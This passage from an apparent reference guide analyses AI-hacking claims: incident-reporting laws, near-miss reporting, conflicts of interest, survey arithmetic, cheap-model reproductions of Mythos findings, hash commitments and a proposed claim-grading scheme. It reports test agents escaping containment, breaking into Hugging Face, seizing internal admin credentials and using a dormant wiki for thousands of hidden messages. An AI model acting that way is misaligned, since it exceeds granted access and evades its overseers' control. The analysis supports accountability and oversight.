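The New York report can be very brief. According to IRMI, an insurance publisher, it contains the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement", and whether the developer was using the model internally. These details are not enough to fill in the seven lines for an intrusion.

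| Scheme | Status in December 2026 | Deadline | Who receives the report | Must the developer report the test case? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OECD definitions | Voluntary | None | No required recipient | No |
| EU, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Start date needs checking | 2 to 15 days | National authorities | No |
| EU, Article 55 (most capable models) | In force | "Without undue delay"; 5 days for breaches under the code | AI Office | Probably, if the model is on the market; disputed if not |
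| California, SB 53 | In force | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Almost certainly not |
| New York, RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Not yet, and almost certainly not afterwards |

### What the developers reported in 2026

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Officials said in Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that both companies had briefed the Commission before they disclosed the hacks publicly. Press accounts describe Anthropic's briefing and documents it handed over voluntarily, but no formal incident report from the company.

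Anthropic had identified its three intrusions by 24 July and published on 30 July. If the code's five-day limit applied, it expired on 29 July. The officials did not say which day Anthropic told them, so outsiders can't check whether it met the deadline.

The record is less clear for two other events. In one, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki in the spring and used it to exchange messages, leaving roughly 18,000 posts in two months. The Next Web reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed receiving an incident report about it but would not say when it arrived. Euractiv reported on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the incident. The Next Web's account is somewhat stronger because it names the official who confirmed the filing, but a careful writer would mention both.

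Independent researchers also said that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a public software registry, in May and tried to exploit a flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm the attempt. The Commission told Euractiv that it had received no formal report. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly.

The developer first decides whether an event qualifies. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, staff investigate an event and then analyse whether any law requires a report. The AI Office has begun to test such decisions. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. Uuk (2026) covered the Commission's questions to the two companies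 on 24 November in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

The California lawmaker who chairs the responsible committee said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Since the summer's attacks, OpenAI has asked the state to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

### How nuclear regulators rate a near-accident

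Nuclear regulators can treat a near-accident as serious without implying that it hurt anyone. They use the International Nuclear Event Scale, which the International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced in 1990. Levels 1 to 3 are called incidents, and levels 4 to 7 are called accidents.

Officials rate each event on three criteria: its effect on people and the environment, the loss of barriers and control inside the plant, and the damage to "defence in depth", the layers of safeguards that should stop a fault from becoming an accident. The highest of the three ratings becomes the event's level. An event that only weakens safeguards can be rated no higher than level 3.

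In 1989 a fire at the Vandellòs power station in Spain disabled several safety systems but released no radiation. It is rated level 3 on the International Nuclear Event Scale because so little protection remained. An event can also be rated level 3 because a worker received more than ten times the legal annual dose limit, so a reader needs to know which criterion led to the rating.

A similar scheme for AI would rate the test case low for its consequences and higher for its failed safeguards, because the model got out of its test and into someone else's system. AISI's failed attack on a software maintainer would get similar ratings. Publishing both ratings, instead of only the higher one, would avoid the problem with level 3.

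### Whether developers should report near misses

Aviation has gone furthest in collecting near misses. Under international rules, the difference between an accident and a serious incident "lies only in the result". Investigators can study an aircraft that nearly hit a mountain for the same reasons as one that did.

In December 1974 a TWA crew misunderstood an instruction on the approach to Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the United States had no national system for warning pilots at other airlines. After the crash, the country set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976 and now receives around 100,000 reports a year from pilots and others.

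The events of 2026 followed a similar sequence. OpenAI's agents were already misusing the German wiki in the spring, and an internal team saw warning signs in late May. Anthropic's earliest intrusion dates from April. If either company had told other developers about these events in June, they would all have had a reason to check whether their tests could reach the internet. But a duty to report would have helped only with events the developers knew about. Outside researchers found the wiki, and Anthropic didn't search its old tests until late July.

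*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines incidents to include events that "did or could have caused harm". The software industry group BSA (2025) argued instead, in its response to the Commission, that reports should focus on serious harms.

BSA has a point about the volume of reports. Models try to get around restrictions so often in tests that reporting every attempt would make the important cases hard to find. If 1% of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed had contained such an attempt, the company would have had to send about 1,400 reports, with the three real intrusions among them.

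Counts of near misses are also poor statistics, because they rise when developers search harder, even if models behave no worse. The aviation system warns users of its data that voluntary reports can't show how often something happens. A chart that combined near misses with break-ins might show AI hacking getting worse only because developers had started to look for it.

These are good arguments against treating every near miss alike, but they don't justify waiting for injuries or a billion dollars in damage. Aviation analysts screen incoming reports and study only some of them in depth. Arnold and Llerena suggest that AI developers could combine and anonymise some reports and send them periodically. Their proposal would still cover model theft and loss of control even if nobody was harmed.

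A workable rule would require an individual report whenever a model gets into a system outside the developer's control without permission. The known cases from the summer of 2026 would have produced a handful of reports, without anyone first having to decide whether catastrophic risk had increased. For attempts that failed inside the test, a quarterly count would be enough if it included the number of runs searched and a description of any new method. Authorities should publish separate figures for intrusions and failed attempts.

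Developers also need to be able to report what they find without being punished. If regulators fine a company for each intrusion it finds by searching its old tests, other companies will have a reason not to search. The US aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, and NASA runs the system so that the regulator doesn't handle the reports itself. The Commission has made a smaller concession, stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

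## Checking claims made by those who gain from them

Most claims about AI hacking come from people or companies who gain if others believe them. Even when the law requires a developer to report an intrusion, the developer writes the report. Readers can't avoid such sources, because the people with the best evidence are usually among them, but readers can check what they publish.

### Who gains from a large claim, and who from a small one

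| Who | What a large claim can bring | What a small claim can bring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI developers | Sales, investment, support for restricting access to powerful models | Fewer lawsuits, less attention from regulators |
| Security firms | Demand for protection | A reputation for calm advice, or a rival's product that looks less special |
| Victims | An excuse, if the attacker seems unstoppable | Customers' trust, smaller fines |
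| Researchers and journalists | Attention and funding | Attention for a debunking |

The same company can have reasons both to exaggerate and to play down its model's hacking. According to flyingpenguin, Anthropic charges about five times as much for Mythos as for its public Opus model, and filed confidentially for a share offering on 1 June 2026. Investors will like to hear that the model is powerful, but not that it has broken into other companies. Anthropic also argued for releasing Mythos Preview to a limited group first, so that defenders could start work before similar models became widely available. That argument holds only if the model is both dangerous and ahead of its rivals. Some of the firms trying out Mythos, including Google, Nvidia and Cisco, are investors in Anthropic, so their praise isn't disinterested either.

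Critics also have audiences to please. In its June summary, flyingpenguin says that all eight open-weight models tested matched Mythos in detecting a flaw, but doesn't mention that the testers had given those models the flawed code.

A source's interests alone do not predict what it will say. The security chief of Barracuda played down the threat in *The Mythos Hype Index* (Kjoelen, 2026), although the company sells protection and might be expected to exaggerate it. Kjoelen gave the predictions about AI-found flaws a "hype score" of 94 out of 100 in May, partly on the evidence that fewer than 200 CVE records credited a language model.

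This small claim needed as much checking as a large one. The count left out flaws that were still secret and, as Kjoelen acknowledged, flaws whose finders hadn't mentioned using AI. Epoch AI found that, a month later, the number of serious flaws at large software organisations was far above its previous record.

### How one answer can become $10 billion

Estimates of the cost of cybercrime often come from surveys, and a few answers can determine the result. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) gives the example of a survey of 1,000 people meant to represent 200 million. Each answer stands for 200,000 people, so one person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the national total.

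Mistakes in surveys of losses don't cancel out, because people can exaggerate a loss by any amount but can't report one below zero.

Suppose a security firm surveys 1,000 companies in a country that has 200,000. Twenty say that an AI-assisted attack cost them money. Nineteen of them lost $5,000 each, and the last one either lost $5,000 as well or says it lost $2 million:

| | Last company says $5,000 | Last company says $2 million |
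| --- | --- | --- |
| Total reported | $100,000 | $2,095,000 |
| Median loss among the 20 victims | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Mean loss among the 20 victims | $5,000 | $104,750 |
| Estimate for the whole country | $20 million | $419 million |

One company's answer has multiplied the national estimate by 21. If another company had forgotten its loss altogether, the estimate would have fallen by only $1 million.

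Something similar nearly happened in a 2006 survey of identity theft by the US Federal Trade Commission. The commission discarded two of about 5,000 answers because one did not describe identity theft and the other didn't fit the record. It estimated the total loss at $15.6 billion. Including the two answers would have added $37.3 billion, for a total of about $53 billion, close to the commission's estimates of $47 billion in 2004 and $54 billion in 2008. Someone who saw only the three published totals might think identity theft had fallen sharply in 2006 and then risen again.

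Deleting every large answer would also be a mistake, because a few victims really do suffer most of the losses. The theft from Binance in October 2026, for example, was worth $6.3 billion. A random survey will usually miss a loss that large and underestimate the total, but it will greatly overestimate the total if it happens to include one.

Rare crimes are especially hard to survey. If 1% of people are victims and another 1% make up their answers, half of the reported victims could be imaginary. Asking about AI adds another problem, because most victims can't tell whether an attacker used it. Florêncio and Herley thought surveys were likely to produce overestimates when they asked about something respondents could not observe, such as how much a thief had gained.

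They advise ignoring any survey that doesn't disclose its method, and any estimate that gives the mean without the median or some other measure of how concentrated the losses are. In the example above, the mean loss is 21 times the median, so a reader given both figures could tell that one or two answers had produced most of the total. They were harshly criticizing the surveys of 2011, but the arithmetic applies to any survey that scales up a few large losses.

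### The paper that blamed AI for 80% of ransomware

In April 2025, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues wrote that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks. Their working paper, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, came from the MIT Sloan School of Management. Two of its four authors worked there, and the other two worked for Safe Security, a company that sells software for managing cyber risk.

The paper lists eight gangs that it calls "AI-enabled" and counts 2,272 attacks by them, out of 2,811 recorded attacks:

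2,272 / 2,811 = 80.83%

The numerator includes every attack by those eight gangs, whether or not it involved AI. If a gang once used a chatbot to translate a ransom note, this method would count all of its attacks as driven by AI. The result also depends heavily on a few labels. One gang, LockBit, accounts for 815 of the attacks, and without it the share falls to 52%.

The evidence for the labels is weak. For 314 attacks by the gang Akira in 2024, the paper cites a web page whose title describes Akira as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025". It also lists WannaCry and NotPetya as AI-powered attacks, although both were worms from 2017 that spread by following fixed instructions. The paper's total for recorded attacks also appears to include only ten gangs. A later table lists ten "AI associated" gangs whose attacks in 2024 add up to 2,811, exactly that total. The 80.83% figure would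 then be eight gangs' share of the attacks by those ten, not a share of all ransomware attacks.

The trade press repeated the figure without mentioning these problems. In September, Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that AI had powered 80.83% of the attacks and that the statistic "isn't theoretical".

Security researchers then criticized the paper, as TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) recounts. Kevin Beaumont, who monitors many of the gangs, called it "almost complete nonsense" and denied that nearly all of them used AI. MIT Sloan replaced the paper with a note that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". Siegel replied that the paper's main points were that ransomware gangs were using AI more, that someone should find a way to measure this, and that companies could prepare. That position is reasonable, but it is weaker than the claim in the paper's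 subtitle, "When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven".

Critics also alleged a conflict of interest. Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* reports that Safe Security was funding the collaboration and that two MIT professors sat on its board. Safe Security's *Technical Advisory Board* partly supports the claim about the board, since it lists Siegel as a technical adviser, which is a different role from company director. The paper's title page gives only his MIT posts. Safe Security had also advertised prediction models "co-developed with MIT" in a press release carried by SecurityInfoWatch. The paper recommends using AI to quantify cyber risk and cites a Safe Security web page for this.

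The 80% figure fails because of how the paper counted, and a reader who knew nothing about the authors could have found the problem by adding up the table. The ties don't prove that the figure is wrong, but knowing about them would have given readers a good reason to check the table.

### Are incident reports a kind of advertising?

In July 2026, OpenAI admitted that the intruder at Hugging Face was its own AI. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks on the internet, warned in *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* that such disclosures "double as capability marketing". OpenAI had written the account itself while still investigating, and the story of a model that escaped and hacked a partner also showed how capable the model was. The centre advised readers to treat OpenAI's framing as marketing until someone independent corroborated it.

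The main reply is that the disclosures harmed the companies that made them. OpenAI's disclosure led to talk of prosecution and demands for action in the US Congress, and the EU's AI Office later questioned both OpenAI and Anthropic. A reputation for building dangerous models can also harm a company. Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* notes that Anthropic abruptly withdrew Mythos from customers after a US government directive suspended access for foreigners.

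A statement that hurts whoever makes it deserves more credit. But this supports OpenAI's account less than it first appears to, because Hugging Face had already published its own account of the attack and the truth might have come out anyway. It supports Anthropic's account more strongly, because neither of the victims Anthropic got in touch with before publishing had noticed anything.

A disclosure can include both admissions that harm the developer and claims that benefit it. OpenAI's admission that its test was badly contained is easy to believe, and the victim's logs confirm the break-in. Its description of the event as the first known autonomous AI cyberattack needs more checking, because it makes the model sound impressive and one victim's logs can't establish that nothing similar happened earlier. Statements that the damage was limited also need checking, because a developer facing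 investigations would like readers to believe them.

### What outside checks can establish

| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confirmation by the victim or maintainer | The break-in happened, or the flaw is real | Whether an AI did the work, and with how much help |
| Paid outside reviewers | The findings they received hold up when someone else tests them | The findings they never received |
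| Independent evaluators with access | What a model did in their tests, or what the records they read contain | Records the developer kept back |
| Reproduction by rivals | Other systems can do the same task | Whether the task was as hard as the original one |
| A hash published in advance | The details existed by a certain date and haven't changed since | Whether the finding is real or serious |

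Maintainers have little to gain from confirming a flaw in their own program, so their confirmation is good evidence. Their rejection is weaker evidence, because they may want to avoid the work of fixing the flaw or the embarrassment of admitting it. A victim who confirms a break-in has a similar reason to play down what the attacker took.

Paid reviewers can do honest work and still give a misleading overall picture. The firms that Anthropic hired can't vouch for the thousands of findings they haven't seen. Anthropic also warns on its dashboard that a firm may have wrongly marked a finding as real or false, and calls the number of patches a more reliable guide to impact than the number of confirmed findings. A report that relies on paid reviewers should disclose who chose what they looked at, whether their fee depended on what they found, and whether the client could edit their conclusions.

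Independent evaluators such as AISI have no product to sell, but they depend on developers for access. AISI also has an interest in how accidents during tests are reported, because models it was testing attacked real people in July. Its statement that no harm resulted would be stronger if the people concerned had confirmed it.

Companies that try a model on their own software can provide useful evidence, especially if they report its faults as well as its strengths. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found that Mythos Preview was clearly better at combining several flaws into a working attack. Cloudflare also warned that AI models report bugs whether or not the code has any, and that hedged findings "vastly outnumber the solid ones".

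### Did cheaper models find what Mythos found?

Two of the flaws that Anthropic used to show what Mythos Preview could do were in the operating systems FreeBSD and OpenBSD. Within weeks, others reported that much cheaper models could find them too. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* covered two such studies under a headline that went further than they did. The experiments tested different things:

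| Who | What the models had to search | What this tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AISLE, first test | A short piece of code that contained the flaw, with hints | Recognising a flaw |
| AISLE, second test | The whole FreeBSD and OpenBSD kernels (the core of each system) | Finding a flaw that was already public |
| clearbluejar | About 50 FreeBSD files | Finding the same flaw in a smaller area |
| Niels Provos | OpenBSD's old flaw, then code with no known flaw | Finding a known flaw, then unknown ones |

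AISLE sells a rival system for finding flaws, so it gains if Mythos looks ordinary. In its first test all eight models spotted the FreeBSD flaw, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens. But *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the arguments of Mythos sceptics, objects that AISLE had told the models where to look and what kind of flaw to look for.

Recognising a flaw in a few lines is much easier than finding one in a large program, mainly because of false alarms. In the forum discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, a commenter noted that AISLE's models got 18 out of 18 flawed examples right but also raised false alarms on 12 of 18 sound ones. Suppose a program consists of 10,000 pieces of code, 10 of which have a flaw. A model with those error rates would report all 10, along with 6,660 of the 9,990 sound pieces. Someone would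 have to check about 667 reports for each real flaw. Eighteen examples are too few to measure the false alarm rate precisely, but even a much lower rate would produce far more false reports than real ones.

AISLE's second test dealt with part of this objection. In *System Over Model*, Fort acknowledges that the first test gave models "the right snippet of code". Fort then built a simple scanner that sent the complete kernels to cheap models, and it detected the FreeBSD flaw. The scan reportedly cost under $100. This is much better evidence, though Fort already knew about the flaw when designing the scanner and could recognise it among the results. Readers also need the number of false alarms to judge whether the scanner would help someone who didn't know about the flaw.

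An outsider's attempt to repeat the work shows how much knowing the answer can help. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran AISLE's scanner with two open-weight models, and at first both seemed to have missed the flaw. A further run changed that result, and flyingpenguin reports that the flaw was recovered. Someone looking for unknown flaws might well have stopped after the first run, because they would have had no reason to think the scanner had missed anything.

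In *The day after the zero-days*, Provos (2026) recalls adding the faulty code behind the OpenBSD flaw in November 1998. *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model* reports that Provos found that flaw again, as well as new ones, with publicly available models. The new flaws are the best evidence in this group, because nobody could have told the models where they were. Provos used a custom scaffold and concluded that finding flaws depends more on the scaffold than on having the most advanced model.

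flyingpenguin raises a different doubt about the FreeBSD flaw. It argues that another project had fixed the same code in 2007, so Mythos could have learned of the fix in training. If that is right, the cheaper models could have learned of it too, and their success is equally poor evidence that they can discover something new.

Together, these experiments are good evidence against the claim that only Mythos can find such flaws. They don't show that Mythos failed to find them, and they provide little evidence about its ability to turn flaws into working attacks, which Anthropic also advertised. flyingpenguin mentions that the firm Calif.io wrote an exploit for the FreeBSD flaw in about four hours with the older Claude Opus 4.6, but doesn't specify how much of the work people did.

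The reproductions weaken the argument for restricting access to Mythos, because a restriction gains little time if other models can already do the same work. But if a $100 scan can find serious flaws, attackers can afford one too, so the reproductions are a weak reason to worry less, although sceptics often cite them as one.

### Publishing a hash before the details

A developer that has found an unpatched flaw can't publish the details without helping attackers, but it can publish a hash of them. A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, and changing one character gives a very different one. With a sound modern hash function, nobody has a practical way to find two texts that give the same hash.

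The process works like this:

1. The developer writes down the details of the flaw and calculates their hash.
2. It publishes the hash and keeps the details secret.
3. After the maintainer has released a fix, it publishes the details.
4. Anyone can calculate the hash of those details and compare it with the one published earlier.

If the two hashes match, the developer had exactly those details when it published the hash, so it can't have copied the finding from someone else or made it sound more serious afterwards. The details should include some random characters, because otherwise an attacker could guess likely descriptions, hash each one and look for a match.

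Anthropic's public list had 7,349 of these hashes on 2 November 2026. The list uses SHA-3-512, a standard function with a 512-bit output. Anthropic takes the date beside each hash from its own records and warns that the date can be earlier than the day it calculated or first listed the hash. An outsider can rely on the date only with separate evidence, such as a copy of the list that someone else saved that day.

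Hashes also don't prevent a developer from choosing which findings to reveal. A developer could publish hashes for a thousand guesses and later disclose only the ten that were right. Anthropic reduces this problem by marking withdrawn entries on its list instead of deleting them, so readers can count them. But the list covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, and it is less than a fifth as long as the list of candidates. A hash doesn't show that a flaw is real or that an AI found it either, since a false report can also be hashed.

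### Interests to declare

A report on AI hacking should declare the following, whether its claim is large or small:

- who paid for the work, including any free access to AI models
- the authors' jobs, advisory posts and shareholdings in companies that the claim could help or hurt
- any product, price or access restriction that depends on the claim
- any lawsuit, investigation or share offering that gives the source a reason to play something up or down
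- who chose the outside reviewers and the material they saw, and who could edit or delay their report

Two sentences would have been enough for the ransomware paper: "Two of the authors work for Safe Security, which sells software for managing cyber risk and helps fund this research. A third, Michael Siegel, is on the company's technical advisory board."

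## Grading a claim by its outcome and its evidence

A reader who knows who paid for a report still has to work out what it claims happened and how well the evidence supports that. The scheme below gives each claim a number for its outcome and a letter for its evidence. The scheme is this reference's own proposal and nobody has tested it, though the idea of rating two things separately comes from intelligence work and medicine.

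| Outcome level | What happened, according to the claim |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | Nothing yet, but someone projects that it could |
| 1 | An AI did it in a test environment |
| 2 | Someone confirmed a flaw in real software, without any unauthorised access |
| 3 | An attacker got into a real system, or changed it, without permission |
| 4 | People or organisations suffered harm that someone has measured |

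| Evidence grade | Support for the claim |
| --- | --- |
| D | The claimant asserts it without details that others can check |
| C | The claimant has published its method and data |
| B | The affected party confirms it, or a reviewer who saw the records does |
| A | A party with no stake corroborates it from evidence held separately |

An intrusion that the victim has confirmed is therefore 3B. Where nobody has established an answer, the entry is "unknown" instead of a code.

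Two lines of text go with the code. The first states what the AI contributed. It needs its own evidence grade, because a company can prove that thieves took its money without knowing whether an AI helped them. The second states what could have happened and the assumptions behind that claim.

### Why one scale isn't enough

A rumour of an enormous theft and a carefully documented laboratory test might both score in the middle of a single scale of seriousness. Readers couldn't tell from the score whether to worry about the attack or doubt the report. With two scales, the rumour is graded 4D and the test could be graded as high as 1A.

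Intelligence services have rated sources and information separately since the Second World War, when British naval intelligence developed the Admiralty Code, which NATO still uses. A letter from A to E rates how reliable the source has been, and a number from 1 to 5 rates how credible the information is. F means that nobody can judge the source's reliability, and 6 means the same for the information's credibility. A trusted informant's report that contradicts everything else on the subject can be rated A5, so the informant's good record doesn't hide the contradiction.

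People find it hard to keep the two ratings apart. They mostly assign matching pairs, such as A1 or B2, and tend to treat a reliable source as a sign that the information is true. People also read the codes inconsistently. In a 1975 experiment, US army captains judged the same codes in two different tasks, and their answers were ambiguous or contradictory for about a third of the comparisons. Anyone who grades claims about AI hacking will probably have similar trouble. A dramatic outcome could make weak evidence look better than it is, or a grader could give a famous laboratory's claim a B when it deserves a D.

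Both ratings in the Admiralty Code are about trust, but in the proposed scheme only the letter is. The proposed scheme does not rate a source's past record, because few sources in this field have a long enough record to score, and because a developer can exaggerate its model's ability and play down the damage in the same report.

A closer parallel comes from medicine, where many guideline developers use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate the quality of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. They separately label their advice "strong" or "conditional". *Moving toward the Development and Effective Implementation of High-Quality Guidelines*, a review for children's surgeons, points out that good evidence doesn't always lead to a strong recommendation, and that weaker evidence can support one. For example, excellent evidence that two drugs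 work equally well gives no reason to strongly recommend one over the other.

Some medical guidelines print the two ratings as a pair. *Chemoprophylaxis, diagnosis, treatments, and discharge management of COVID-19* uses 1A for a strong recommendation based on high-quality evidence and 1C for a strong recommendation based on poor evidence. The number in these grades rates the recommendation, so a doctor who sees "1C" next to a hacking test will need the key to interpret it.

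*Towards new recommendations to reduce the burden of alcohol-induced hypertension* explains that GRADE users rate the evidence for each outcome across all the studies, not the quality of each study. Graders of AI hacking reports should likewise grade each claim and never the report as a whole, since one report can contain strong evidence of an intrusion and a guess about its cause.

GRADE's "directness" criterion also helps with grading tests. According to *The need to reform our assessment of evidence from clinical trials*, the quality of evidence depends on study design, how well the researchers carried the study out, whether results agree across studies, and directness, which is how far the results apply to other cases. A well-run test on an undefended practice network is direct evidence about that network but only indirect evidence about a bank. The proposed scheme therefore treats these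 as two claims. "The model finished the simulated attack" is level 1, while "The model could break into a bank" is level 0, however good the test was.

### Two other ways to label information

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* comes from an industry body of AI developers and covers tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. It sorts information by who should receive it:

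- **The public** gets the research question, the general method, the main findings and the study's limitations.
- **Trusted networks**, such as government agencies, other developers and selected researchers, also get detailed methods and full descriptions of the threat.
- **A few parties who need it** get specific weaknesses in a model, along with training data and private test sets.

If a test exposes an exploitable weakness, the Forum advises against publishing the finding until the developer has fixed the problem.

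These tiers determine who is told what. They don't rate the evidence, and a public finding can be much weaker than a private one. But they do affect the grade, because graders can only judge the evidence they can see. A newspaper might grade a claim D when an agency that has read the records would grade it B. A public report should give the grade that the public evidence supports, and note if someone has privately seen more.

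The other system has four labels, which Dubach uses for the Hugging Face intrusion. "Confirmed" means that named evidence supports the claim. "Assessed" means that a named source has identified the evidence and interpreted it. "Unknown" means that the investigation hasn't established the answer. "Corrected" means that a later, dated statement has changed an earlier one.

Newspaper readers can understand these words without a key, which is an advantage over codes. But "confirmed" is too broad, because it could apply both to a figure that a developer published from its own records (C in the proposed scheme) and to one that an outside reviewer had checked against those records (B). "Corrected" describes a claim's history, so a claim can be both corrected and confirmed.

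The letter grades work badly for motives, so a graded report should mark any account of them "assessed". In the summary that Schneier reprints, Hugging Face introduced its explanation of the agents' behaviour with "As far as we were able to infer", and outside reviewers later gave a somewhat different explanation. Investigators can use logs to confirm which commands the agents ran, but any account of why they ran them is an interpretation.

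### How to grade a report

1. Split the report into single claims.
2. Give each claim an outcome level and an evidence grade, with a reason for both.
3. Write what the AI contributed, and grade that separately.
4. Write what could have happened, with the assumptions.
5. Date the entry.
6. Revise it when the evidence changes, and leave the old code visible.

Splitting takes the most care. Betz (2026), in *Binance details how a fake job interview led to a $6.3B crypto*, reported the Binance theft for Fox Business under a summary that put the $6.3 billion loss down to a sham interview and one of the company's own AI tools. That one sentence contains or implies four claims:

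| Claim | Code |
| --- | --- |
| Thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance | 4B |
| A fake job interview got malware onto an engineer's computer | 3B |
| The attackers used an internal AI tool to take control of two developers' systems | 3B |
| They could not have done it without the AI tool | Unknown |

A headline that depends on several claims should get the lowest grade among them. If it depends on four independent claims that are each 90% likely to be true, the chance that all four are true is 0.9^4, or about 66%.

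In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) use a similar method to argue that a model is too weak at hacking to add much risk. They break a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each directly. They write down the assumption behind each step and any "defeaters", which are reasons why the claim might fail anyway. For example, a developer might argue that a model is bad at finding flaws because it failed a set of test tasks, but this holds only if the tasks resemble real work.

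The line on what could have happened should also state its assumptions. For Hugging Face, it might read, "Altered software could have reached users, assuming that the agents could have got a change into a release and that nobody would have noticed." Anyone who knows how Hugging Face checks its releases can then dispute those assumptions instead of arguing over whether the scenario is alarmist.

Grades need dates because they can change within days. On 16 July, Hugging Face wrote that it had not identified the model, so the answer to "Which AI did this?" was "unknown". By 27 July, "OpenAI's models did this" was a B, because the victim's timeline linked the agents to OpenAI's test. Claims can also get weaker. Dubach notes that on 30 July Hugging Face changed its description of what the agents had found from answer keys to datasets with an apparent connection to the test. An entry that had called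 them answer keys would have needed a dated correction.

### Six graded cases

| Claim | Code | Reason for the level | Reason for the grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 runs in April 2026 | 1C | The network was a simulation | AISI ran the test and published its own method and results |
| The 31,590 candidate flaws that outside firms had not reviewed by November are real | 0D | Nobody has confirmed them | Outsiders can't see most of the details |
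| A flaw that Claude reported, and the maintainer has since fixed, was real | 2B | It was in real software, and the claim involves no intrusion | The maintainer confirmed it by releasing a fix |
| GTG-1002 broke into "a handful" of organisations | 3D | The claim is about real intrusions | Anthropic gave no exact number, named no victims and did not explain how it validated the intrusions |
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | 3B | They ran code on real servers; nobody has published a measure of the harm | Hugging Face confirmed it from its own logs |
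| Thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance | 4B | The loss has a figure | Binance, the victim, confirmed it |

The codes alone don't show how different these cases are, so each needs its two lines of text. The letters in brackets grade the AI's contribution.

| Case | What the AI contributed | What could have happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones | Carried out the attack from a starting point inside the network (C) | A break-in at a similar company, if the attacker already had access and nobody was watching |
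| Unreviewed candidates | Flagged them (C) | Attacks using the real ones, if attackers found them first and could reach the flawed code |
| Patched flaw | Found it (C) | Attacks on users who had not installed the fix |
| GTG-1002 | 80 to 90% of the tactical work, according to Anthropic (D) | Break-ins at all of the roughly 30 targets, if the same methods had worked on the rest |
| Hugging Face | Carried out the intrusion without a person approving each step (B) | Altered software reaching users, if a change had got into a release unnoticed |
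| Binance | Attackers used an internal AI tool in one step (B); whether they needed it is unknown | A larger theft, if the same service controlled more money and nobody had stopped the transfers |

The AI's contribution needs its own grade because a maintainer's fix confirms the flaw but not who found it. The patched flaw is therefore graded B, and Claude's role in finding it is graded C. Willison (2026) links to a similar case, JFrog's release notes for its Artifactory software, which list eight CVEs credited to OpenAI. The notes are good evidence that the flaws existed, but they don't establish how much of the work OpenAI's models did.

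The total number of patches also needs a separate grade. Anthropic counted 629 by November, but its dashboard and public list had disagreed in August, so the total gets a C even though each published fix supports a B.

None of the six reaches A, but some could without much work. Anyone can read the fix for a flaw in open-source software and try the attack on the old version, so one outsider with no stake could raise such a claim to A. Part of the Binance claim is also easy to check. Constantin reports that the thieves drained 233.46 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, from five wallets within four minutes. XRP transfers appear on a public ledger, so an analyst with no stake could verify that figure without Binance's help. For GTG-1002, the quickest improvement would come from a victim confirming its own intrusion, which would raise that one claim from D to B.

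### Hard borders between levels

**Exposed data with no known misuse** could be level 3 or level 4. If an intruder could have opened some files but there is no evidence that anyone did, the claim is level 3 and the files belong on the line about what could have happened. If logs show that an intruder opened the personal records of 12 customers, a counted number of people have lost some privacy, even if nobody ever misuses the information. The claim is therefore level 4, with the note "12 people, no known misuse".

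The Hugging Face intrusion stays at level 3 under this rule. The agents reached five customer datasets, but that number measures access, not the owners' losses. Hugging Face's staff worked around the clock on the response, which must have cost a good deal, but the company gave no figure for hours or money in its July disclosure. The entry should therefore read "3B, some harm certain, amount not measured".

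Oddly, this puts 12 opened records at a higher level than one of the most serious intrusions of the year. A victim could also keep an event at level 3 by never measuring the harm. The alternative is to let graders estimate the harm, but then level 4 would include guesses. Requiring the words "not measured" is better, because it stops readers from taking level 3 to mean that nobody was harmed.

When **a model breaks into its own developer's systems**, a grader has to decide whether those systems were part of the test. A system should count as real if people or programs depended on it for anything besides the test. OpenAI reports that agents under test obtained administrator credentials for its internal copy of Artifactory on 26 June, before the attack on Hugging Face, and that their heavy use made the service unavailable late on 4 July. OpenAI used this service to supply software to other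 research, so the claim is level 3. The outage did some harm, but the amount is again unmeasured.

A failed attack on a real target doesn't fit any level. Dubach reports that Hugging Face's controls denied 84 of the agents' operations against stores of credentials and keys. Those attempts took place outside a test environment but gave the agents no access. The least bad option is to grade such attempts level 0 and add the words "attempted and failed", so that nobody mistakes them for a forecast.

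### Hard borders between grades

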